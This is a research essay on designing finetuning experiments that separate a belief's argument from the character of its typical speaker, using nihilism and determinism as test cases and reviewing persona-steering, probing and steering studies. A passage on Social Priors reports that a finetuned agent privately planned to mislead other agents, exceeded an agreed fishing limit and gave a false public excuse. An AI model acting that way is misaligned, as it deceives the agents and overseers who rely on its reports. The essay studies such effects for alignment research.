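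The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. For a while, the model could list its intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Jose and Stastny's model had the same gap between its statements and its behavior. A model trained on the nurse's essays could likewise state that nihilism leaves plenty of room for kindness, and then tell the user to forget about her uncle.

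A model can also make the opposite mistake. The DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and trained it on sensible examples of this. It learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Similarly, if all the nurse's essays pair nihilism with tenderness, a model might learn to be tender with everyone without connecting tenderness to nihilism. Its warmer advice about the uncle would then look like evidence that the pairing had worked.

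### Liberals who want a bigger army

Models have trouble with unusual combinations of views even when they are only prompted to express them, not trained to. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely among real people, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. They asked seven models to write statements as various people, each with a stated opinion, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each statement supported that opinion. The table shows how often the statements did, averaged over the seven models.

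| Subject of the opinion | Opinion alone | Opinion with a typical holder | Opinion with an atypical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Naming a typical holder made almost no difference, so the models could already argue for these opinions. They did worse when the speaker was someone who wouldn't usually hold the opinion, and sometimes argued for the stereotypical view instead. But many real people hold views that don't fit the stereotype. According to the survey data that Liu, Diab and Fried used, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

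All seven models are now old. The strongest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no trouble with atypical speakers on race or gender, but its success rate on politics fell from 100% to 83.5%. Current models probably follow such an explicit instruction better.

Language models still seem to assume a great deal about a person's opinion when no instruction specifies it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answer survey questions as people with particular backgrounds. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% in the models' answers. Larger models exaggerated such links at least as much as the smallest one.

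*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method meant to help models keep a persona's unusual opinions. With it, three small models correctly predicted 38–41% of real people's survey answers, up from 27–29%. But those averages cover typical and atypical people together, so they don't show how much the method helped with unusual combinations. On a different dataset, the method also scored higher than ordinary finetuning on a measure of how much a model exaggerates stereotypes (0.862 against 0.725).

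However, a belief doesn't bring every other belief with it. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) used a human survey to find which opinions on 64 topics tend to go together. Giving a role-playing model one opinion made its answers on related topics much more like those of real people, but not its answers on unrelated topics. A model that takes on nihilism may therefore answer differently about religion but not about recycling.

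These experiments mostly concern how a model plays a role rather than what it learns from documents, but they matter to the developer because a language model also writes her documents. If that model drifts towards the stereotype, some of the essays by kindly nihilists will sound cold. Asking it to invent atypical speakers is also risky, because its idea of what people expect may differ from that of the model she is training. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models guess at facts about their users, used this method for some of its fictional users, telling a model to choose attributes that defy expectations for a person's job.

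### Are nihilists callous, and can determinists be devout?

We can't find out which traits a model associates with nihilism just by thinking about nihilism. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how training a model on one value affects others. They chose 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained four models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, then presented each trained model with dilemmas in which two values conflicted. If *a* is how strongly a model favoured a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a′* is how strongly it did afterwards, the effect is

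G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and G = (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

For example, if training a model on honesty raises its support for patience from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5, because training has closed half the gap between 0.6 and 1.

The researchers then tried to predict G without doing the training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted it, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.45, though a perfect measure of this kind could have reached about 0.89. The developer could similarly compare nihilism and callousness in her own model, but this would give her only a rough prediction, and it might work less well for a metaphysical belief than for a value.

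Without such a measurement, we can only guess, but "nihilists are callous" is probably an old association. People readily attribute cruelty even to atheists, and writers often use "nihilist" as an insult. The nurse's essays would then have to override an existing association, as Jose and Stastny's documents did, and the developer has several thousand essays compared with their 56,000 documents. If her model's advice stays cold, she can't conclude that the argument is responsible.

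The association between nihilism and callousness may still be weaker than the one between reward hacking and misalignment, which Jose and Stastny think could be unusually strong. Training data probably also includes work by Mackie and Joyce, who are not known for callousness. Philosophers like these usually call the view "error theory", a name that may carry less of the stereotype than "nihilism". If an essay used that name, or no name at all, the example of the nurse might have a weaker stereotype to counter.

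A language model has probably already learned that determinists can believe in God and hell, because any large collection of English text includes plenty of Calvinists, such as Jonathan Edwards. The pastor's essays would therefore be easy to learn from, but they would mostly evoke a kind of determinist already in the training data. If the model then became more willing to blame people, it might be following Calvinist arguments about blame or imitating Calvinists, because the developer would have replaced one typical holder of determinism with another.

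Pairing nihilism with an arbitrary trait as well as kindness would help explain a failure to link it with kindness. Suppose the documents describe the nurse and her fellow nihilists as kind people who get up at five in the morning. If the trained model comes to expect nihilists to be early risers but not kind, the documents can attach new traits to nihilism, and the model's earlier associations probably kept it from linking nihilism with kindness. If it expects neither, the documents haven't attached anything, and the developer should improve them before drawing any conclusion about nihilism.

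## How could an experiment tell the argument from the speaker?

An experiment could separate the argument's effect from the speaker's by training copies of one model on essays that vary the belief and the voice independently. If nihilist essays in a neutral voice make the model's advice colder but nihilist essays by hospice nurses don't, the coldness probably comes from the speaker. If nihilism makes the advice about equally cold in both voices, the argument becomes a more likely cause. No published study appears to have done this with a metaphysical belief, or to have given any implanted belief to speakers of different characters. Two studies come fairly close, and the developer could borrow a good deal from both.

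### The closest published tests

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* presents each of six beliefs in four ways. Three of the beliefs are that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the other three are their opposites. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone who holds it. The researchers trained a separate copy of each of ten open models on each belief's reactions. They then gave every copy 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief, and recorded which reply the copy gave the highest probability.

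The training reactions covered only what goes through someone's mind in the moment, but the test also covered how people cope, what they remember and how they explain events. If a copy had learned only the wording of the reactions, its answers to these other questions should have changed in no particular direction. If it had learned a gloomy tone, it should have chosen all three negative beliefs more often. Copies chose the belief they were trained on about 17% of the time before training and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterward, and general gloominess or cheerfulness could explain only part of this increase. On questions that both could answer, copies trained to believe they were incapable also answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as copies trained to believe they were capable.

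For three of the models, the researchers presented the same sentences as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows how many percentage points the trained belief gained on the other questions.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
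| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The thought record was in the first person but had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so the extra effect of the model's own replies seems to come from their being replies rather than from the word "I". Copies trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements of Sam slightly more than their judgements of themselves, but they also changed their judgements of Jordan, who never appeared in the training data. Reading about somebody else's outlook had at least half the effect of expressing it. These results should worry the developer, whose essays aren't replies either.

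The experiment can't separate the argument from the speaker, because Sam has no character apart from the thoughts, and anyone who believes they are incapable is already a certain sort of person. A copy that says "I don't know" could be inferring that it probably doesn't know, or imitating people who lack confidence. Nihilism is easier to separate from its holder because it isn't a belief about the holder.

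*Social Priors* is a better example to follow when writing the documents. It tested whether descriptions of the people who use AI systems affect how a model treats people. The team started with 1,625 scenarios, such as a researcher using an AI system to survey a field, and wrote a plan for each document. A language model then wrote four versions from each plan, one in which users mostly wanted to help others, one in which they wanted to exploit others, one in which they wanted to advance their own careers, and one in which they just wanted to finish the task. Each version went into a separate set of 12,358 training documents, so the sets differed in the users' motives but hardly at all in subject or genre.

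Copies of Qwen3-32B trained on the exploitative version became suspicious and saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests. No other copy did so for more than 2%. In a game, the model could send part of $10 to another player, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. The suspicious copies sent $0.08 on average when the player had a record of returning very little, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. A model that had merely become mean would presumably have kept its money both times, so the suspicion looks like a conclusion from what the documents said about people.

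However, the same copies also behaved badly. The researchers put one copy in a group with four ordinary agents, and the group had to share a lake for twelve months without overfishing it. All 15 groups failed, and in every run the suspicious agent privately planned to mislead the others in the first month. Expecting the neighbours to take all the fish is a reason to take some first, but it doesn't obviously explain planning excuses in advance. The copies may therefore have picked up the exploiters' character as well as a low opinion of them.

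The researchers checked whether gloomy text alone was enough to cause the suspicion, and found that stories of misfortunes that were nobody's fault did not cause it. But they never had a different sort of author describe the exploitative users, so the experiment varies the belief without varying the speaker.

Political experiments tend to vary the argument and the speaker together. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, finetuned three models to express positions from the progressive left to the conservative right, partly by having them complete passages from manifestos. The finetuned models expressed these positions much better than models that were only given instructions in a prompt. But a manifesto contains both a party's policies and its voice, so a model could do well on this task by learning either.

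### Six sets of essays

The developer needs six sets of essays, one for each combination of two topics and three voices. One topic is nihilism and the other is unrelated to morality. The voices are a neutral one, like an encyclopaedia's, a typical one, that of a sneering sceptic, and an atypical one, that of a kindly person such as the nurse. She trains several copies of the same original model on each set.

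A philosophical thesis, such as the claim that numbers don't exist, would match nihilism more closely than an unrelated topic like bridge-building, though bridge-building could also serve. According to both theses, a familiar way of talking describes nothing real, so training on essays against numbers would also show how thousands of clever denials of common sense affect a model. The developer would have to leave out arguments that work equally well against moral facts, such as the argument that numbers would be very strange things. She should also check that copies trained on these essays still believe in moral facts.

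The experiment would need to compare the trained copies with each other, which removes any effect they share. Comparing the nihilist copies only with the original model wouldn't be enough, because even a "neutral" set of documents can have its own effect. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers meant to be politically balanced, the model still moved to the right of where it had started.

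*Writing the same argument in three voices.* A language model that changes its voice may also change what it says. *LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles in different political personas. For the main topics, GPT-5-mini's section headings barely overlapped between personas (0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1), while Llama-3.3-70B mostly kept the same headings (0.77 to 0.98). Both models changed most of their phrasing. So the developer should first write an outline for each essay, including every premise and example, and have all three voices follow it.

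The outline can itself carry a voice. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested how well models imitate bloggers. With no other help, a model passed for a blogger 50% of the time when given the blogger's own first sentence to continue, but only 22% of the time when given a neutral summary of the post. An outline adapted from a real sceptic's essay might therefore make the nurse sound a little like him.

All three versions should be equally long and argue equally well. To check the arguments, the developer could have someone rewrite each essay in the same flat prose, then ask readers who don't know which voice it came from to rate its reasoning. The developer would drop any outline whose three versions got clearly different ratings. The nurse's kindness has to show in her manner and her life. If she argues that nihilism leaves her free to be kind, her essay has a premise that the sceptic's lacks.

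No essay should answer a question that the developer will later ask the model. If the test is about visiting an uncle, nobody in the essays should visit, neglect or have opinions about elderly relatives. In the experiment on first-person reactions, one model shifted by 39 points on the third of test items whose expected answers most resembled the training text, and by 15 points on the third that resembled it least. Resemblance wasn't the whole explanation, but it would have made the effect look much larger than it was.

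Each set should have many speakers, so that the model doesn't just learn about one unusual nurse. The kindly set should include perhaps two hundred people with different jobs, ages and ways of being kind, and the sneering set should be just as varied. The same two hundred people should also write about numbers. Several language models should write the texts, in the same proportions for every set, because one model's habits can appear in all its characters. In *LLMpedia*, the mix of small words such as "of" and "but" hardly changed from persona to persona.

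The developer should train at least five copies on each set, for a total of at least 30, and give each copy essays by a different group of speakers. If a result appears in only one or two of the five, it may have come from a few striking characters or from chance.

The experiment should check that all the nihilist copies believe in nihilism equally strongly. If the kindly ones gave warm advice because they had never really accepted nihilism, the experiment would fail without anyone noticing. So every nihilist copy should take the tests that Slocum and colleagues used to measure belief, adapted to moral questions.

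If the model learns nihilism less well from one voice than from another, the developer can train every copy by several different amounts and compare copies that believe it equally strongly. A small amount of training text can be enough to change what a model endorses. In *Social Priors*, a model whose training text included 1% documents about exploitative users endorsed the documents' claims 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% for a model trained only on web pages.

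Two models can hold a belief equally and still behave differently. *Social Priors* includes a second version of its exploitative documents that avoids describing how the AI systems behaved. When the documents made up 1% of the training text, both versions produced the same rate of endorsement, but one model sent a stranger $4.38 on average and the other $5.41. The developer is looking for this kind of difference because, unless it arose by chance, something in the text other than the belief must have caused it.

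How widely a lesson spreads may also depend on the voice. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers gave a model a persona by adding a prefix to its prompts. They first used 8,000 pieces of web text to train it to write under that prefix much as it normally does. In all nine conditions they tried, a new behaviour they then taught it under the same prefix spread more widely to other contexts than it did without the first step. A kindly nurse probably sounds more like a model's usual voice than a sneering sceptic does, so training on her essays could spread nihilism to more of the model's advice than training on his, even if both taught it equally well.

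The developer could measure this with a harmless belief by having both speakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F, then checking whether one of them has more influence on answers about oven repairs. If the nurse does, the developer should expect the nurse to have some of the same advantage when the belief is nihilism.

### The kindly voice needs its own control

Training a model on essays by kind people makes it kinder, whatever the essays are about. A nurse's gentle explanation of numbers to a frightened patient may make the model's advice about uncles warmer, even if it never mentions morality. If the developer compared only a model trained on nihilism in a neutral voice with one trained on nihilism in a kind voice, she couldn't tell whether the kindness had removed the belief's effect or only added its own.

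Suppose she scores each copy's advice for callousness from 0 to 100. The scores in the table are invented, and the last two columns show two ways the experiment might turn out.

| Essays | Neutral voice | Kindly voice, if the speaker matters | Kindly voice, if the effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Nihilism | 30 | 5 | 23 |
| Effect of nihilism | 20 | 1 | 19 |

In any voice *v*, the effect of the belief is

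E(v) = C(nihilism, v) − C(unrelated, v)

where C is the average callousness score. In the neutral voice the effect is 30 − 10 = 20. If nihilism in the kindly voice scores 5, the effect falls to 5 − 4 = 1. Copies that hold the same belief for the same reasons have stopped being callous because someone else voiced it, which points to the speaker.

If nihilism in the kindly voice scores 23, the effect of nihilism is 19 points. Without the essays on numbers, the developer would see only a drop from 30 to 23 and might attribute nearly a quarter of the callousness to the speaker. But the kindly voice lowered the score by 6 when the topic was numbers and by 7 when it was nihilism, so it left the effect of nihilism almost unchanged.

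Subtracting scores can also mislead, because the same change in odds can produce different changes in percentage points. Suppose the score is the percentage of questions on which a copy picks the callous answer, and nihilism raises it from 10% to 30% in the neutral voice. This multiplies the odds of a callous answer by about 3.9. If nihilism multiplied the odds by the same amount in the kindly voice, the score would rise from 4% to about 14%, an increase of 10 points instead of 20.

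So a score of 14 would be hard to interpret, while 5 and 23 would be fairly clear on either scale. The developer should decide which scale to use before she sees the results, and report the results on both. She could also choose questions on which the original model is callous about half the time, since percentages and odds diverge less near 50%.

She can use the typical voice to check that voices matter at all. If a sneering sceptic's essays about numbers don't make the model's advice colder, and a nurse's don't make it warmer, the character in the essays isn't affecting the advice, and changing the nihilist's voice would tell her very little. But if a sneering essay about numbers raised callousness to 25, that would show that manner alone can cause most of the callousness she had blamed on nihilism.

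She will need a lot of questions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant emotional pictures and stories to moral questions and found that they could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was obvious. A pitiful detail about one uncle might therefore affect a model's answer more than the whole training set does. Every copy should get identically worded questions, with emotional details kept to a minimum or balanced across the questions.

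With 400 questions per set, the 19-point difference between an effect of 20 and an effect of 1 would be far larger than its standard error, which would be about 3 points if all the answers were independent. The real uncertainty would be greater, because questions about similar situations tend to get similar answers and copies trained on the same set also differ from each other.

### Two kinds of question

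The developer needs some questions that the belief bears on and some where only the stereotype predicts a change. A single callousness score can't tell the argument from the speaker, because nihilism doesn't support callousness. For nihilism, she might ask the model whether the user has a moral duty to visit her uncle, and separately how much his loneliness should count if the user cares about him. Nihilism bears on the first question but not the second.

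Before training anything, the developer should write down what each explanation predicts. The table gives the main patterns. An "effect" is the difference between the results of training on nihilism and training on the unrelated topic in the same voice.

| Effect on denials of duty | Effect on callousness | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in every voice | None in any voice | The model follows the argument |
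| None in any voice | Large in the neutral voice, small in the kindly one | The model follows the speaker, and nihilism isn't its reason for being callous |
| Similar in every voice | Large in the neutral voice, small in the kindly one | The speaker causes the callousness, and either the argument or the speaker could cause the denials |
| Similar in every voice | Similar in every voice | The model draws a bad inference from nihilism, or the kindly voice failed to dislodge the stereotype |
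| None in any voice | None in any voice | The belief is shallow, or the model keeps ordinary moral talk, as Joyce and Olson recommend |

A mixture of the two explanations seems the most likely result, but it would not show that the model follows arguments. Every nihilist, kind or not, denies that there are duties, so a model that merely imitated the nurse would deny them too. To show that the model follows arguments, the developer has to keep the speaker the same and change the argument.

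Determinism is better suited to this. Suppose the same two hundred people write two sets of essays defending it. In the first set, they add that nobody can deserve to suffer for what earlier events made them do. In the second, they add Edwards's principle that malice is bad because of what it is, whatever caused it. Neither set mentions courts, prisons or what should happen to any particular wrongdoer. If a model learns from the argument, training on the first set should make it less likely to say that a murderer deserves to suffer, while training on the second should have little effect. The speakers' names, jobs and manners can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both sets.

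Even here, a model could associate the premise with a type of person, since people who deny moral desert may have a reputation of their own. So the developer should again include questions that only a stereotype would affect, such as whether to cheat on a test. If both sets of essays increase cheating by the same amount, determinism's reputation is a more likely cause than anything its speakers argued.

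The result is harder to interpret if nihilism makes the model callous in every voice. The model may have wrongly inferred that the uncle doesn't matter because nothing is wrong. Or it may associate nihilists with callousness so strongly that two hundred kind ones couldn't change this. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by testing for traits that no argument could connect with nihilism. Suppose the untrained model associates nihilists with sarcasm, sleeping late and disliking musicals. If the trained copies all start to recommend sleeping late, they have learned about a type of person, since bad reasoning about nihilism alone wouldn't lead to that advice.

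Making the nihilists kind could also clearly shrink the effect on both scales without eliminating it. In that case, each copy of the model may be both making a bad inference and imitating the speaker, or some copies may follow the argument while others follow the speaker. Plotting the five copies separately would help distinguish these cases, because an average effect of 12 could come from five copies with effects of about 12, or from three with effects of 20 and two with none.

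### Objections to the design

*Describing a kind nihilist may reinforce the link between nihilism and callousness.* Documents that argue against a stereotype tend to repeat it, as the failed attempt to praise reward hacking suggests. An essay that calls the nurse "a nihilist, yet kind" has the same weakness. When Chu and colleagues trained models to play people with conflicting views, the models often reduced them to a single consistent type, possibly because the training rewarded consistency. Training might therefore also turn the nurse into a conventional nihilist, or into a kind woman who believes in duty.

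Leaving out the "yet" would help with the first problem. To detect the second, the developer could ask each copy to write a short story about a nihilist, and check whether she remains both nihilistic and kind to the end. *The Personalization Mirage* gives some reason for optimism. It measured how often models guess things about users that the evidence doesn't support. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for users who defied one, and all 12 models had a higher rate for the first group. So models do seem to respond to signs that a person is unusual, at least when she is described in a prompt. The result doesn't show whether they would do the same with training documents.

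The developer could also test the objection by training an extra set of copies on essays that do say "yet kind". If these copies are more callous than copies trained on essays that simply show kind people, the contrast is harmful.

An essay arguing for nihilism has a speaker even when that speaker is atypical. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) attributes to Marks and colleagues the view that a model constantly works out which persona suits the context. If so, replacing a sceptic with a nurse only swaps one character for another, and even an encyclopaedia's voice belongs to some character, perhaps a careful editor, so no set of essays can show what nihilism does by itself.

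This is true, but the experiment doesn't need a text without a speaker, because it measures how much the belief's effect varies between speakers. If nihilism makes the model deny duties about as much whether nurses, sceptics, teenagers or encyclopaedists defend it, the denials don't depend on the differences between these speakers. They all share the argument, but they are also all nihilists, so the experiment also has to change the argument while keeping the speakers the same.

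*The model's reasons may be rationalisations.* If a copy explains that there are no duties and that boredom is therefore decisive, it may have produced the cold advice first, in character, and then found an argument to go with it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model by having it argue about moral dilemmas and judge its own arguments in a tournament. It found that this training could make the model's moral arguments more consistent without improving its judgement.

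The overfishing agent in *Social Priors* gives a cruder example. It privately chose a catch just above the agreed limit because the excess "can be easily explained away", and then told the other agents, "I didn't mean to throw everything off balance." Anyone who saw only the public explanation would have misunderstood why it took the fish.

So the model's stated reasons shouldn't count as an outcome. Taking a reason away is more informative. The developer could tell each copy to assume, for one question, that moral duties exist, and then ask about the uncle again. If the advice depended on nihilism, it should change. If it stays just as cold and only the explanation changes, the stated reason had little influence on the advice.

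Written reasoning can still provide clues. Wang and colleagues found that models rewarded for bad advice mentioned a persona other than ChatGPT in their reasoning considerably more often than models rewarded for good advice. If a copy's reasoning includes a reminder to answer like a jaded philosopher, the developer has some evidence that it is playing a character, though a copy may also play one without mentioning it.

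*A judge may score tone.* A language model judge might give the nurse's copies a low callousness score because they say "I'm so sorry" before telling the user to abandon her uncle. Forced choices avoid the judge. In the experiment on first-person reactions, the researchers didn't have the model write its answers about the 96 situations. They scored each possible reply *r*, made of *n* pieces of text, by its average log-probability in the conversation *c*:

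score(r) = (1/n) × Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* keeps replies from losing just because they are long.

But this method can also pick up tone, because training on gentle essays makes gentle sentences more probable. The researchers found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where training had mostly made certain replies more probable whatever the situation. When they subtracted how probable each reply was after a neutral opening, the shift fell from 22 points to about 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The developer should write the callous and considerate options in the same plain voice and make the same subtraction.

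The researcher should also collect ordinary written advice, since users don't usually give a model a list of options to choose from. Another model could rewrite each reply in neutral prose before a judge sees it. If the forced choices and the rewritten advice agree, tone is unlikely to explain the result. If only the unedited advice differs between voices, the speaker has probably changed only the model's tone.

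### Looking inside the model

Measurements inside the model could show whether a copy has moved towards a callous character, even if its answers are ambiguous. Nadaf gave a model identical words with different introductions and found directions in its activations that separate reckless speakers from cautious ones. The developer could do the same with a nihilist essay. She would tell the untrained model that a callous person wrote it, then that a kind person did, and take the difference between the activations.

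She could then measure how far each trained copy has moved in the callous direction. If the neutral nihilist essays moved the model far, the kindly ones hardly moved it, and the copies that moved farther gave more callous advice, she would have more evidence for speaker-following. She could also remove the direction from the activations during training. If the callousness disappeared but the model still denied that duties exist, the two would probably have different causes.

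A direction can accompany a change without causing it. In *Social Priors*, the models trained on exploitative users moved towards roles such as saboteur, spy and hacker, and away from caregiver and altruist, which suggests a change of character. But pushing models along the combined direction changed the amount of money they sent to other players by no more than $0.09. Limiting how far the models drifted from their usual Assistant character also left the differences in belief and trust largely intact. Either the models' distrust came mostly from what they believed, or the directions didn't capture the part of the character that caused it.

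Removing a direction can block more learning than intended, as it did when Nadaf's model also stopped learning the bad advice. In the nihilism experiment, a model that can't represent a callous author might fail to learn from the sneering essays at all, so the developer would have to check that it still believed nihilism afterwards.

The result can also depend on how the intervention is done. Nadaf mentions an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from such a direction during training increased broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model learned to compensate for the steering. They might have concluded from this result alone that the character reduced misalignment.

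Probes for belief would be useful mainly for checking that every nihilist copy represents nihilism as equally true. *Social Priors* trained its probes on plain statements about cities and Spanish translations. In each model, they scored claims from that model's own documents as truer than claims from the other models' documents. Negating the claims moved the scores in the expected direction, so the probes weren't just responding to familiar words. A probe that works for claims about users may still fail on a contested thesis like nihilism.

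It is also unclear whose belief a probe detects. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks the Assistant prefers, then applied it while the model played other characters. An evil character's preferences were weakly negatively correlated with the Assistant's (r = −0.146), yet the probe predicted them somewhat (r = 0.243). It had apparently learned to detect whatever the current character preferred. A probe for nihilism might give a high score because the model is playing a nihilist.

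The developer could try to add the belief without training on any documents. In the experiment on first-person reactions, the researchers estimated a direction for each belief from 12 test items and added it to an untrained model. At best, this reproduced between 30% and 60% of the effect of training. To get a direction for nihilism, she could subtract the activations on essays about numbers from the activations on nihilist essays in the same voice, then keep only what the differences for the three voices have in common. She would then add this direction to the untrained model and ask it about the uncle.

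The method would remove traits specific to nurses or sceptics, but what remains might not be nihilism alone. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers steered models along a direction that separates affirming consciousness from denying it. The models claimed to be conscious, and they also gave more human-like answers about religion, moral values and hope. Steering along a direction for nihilism could have as many side effects. If the thesis evokes a callous persona in the model no matter who defends it, all three differences will include that persona, and subtraction won't remove it.
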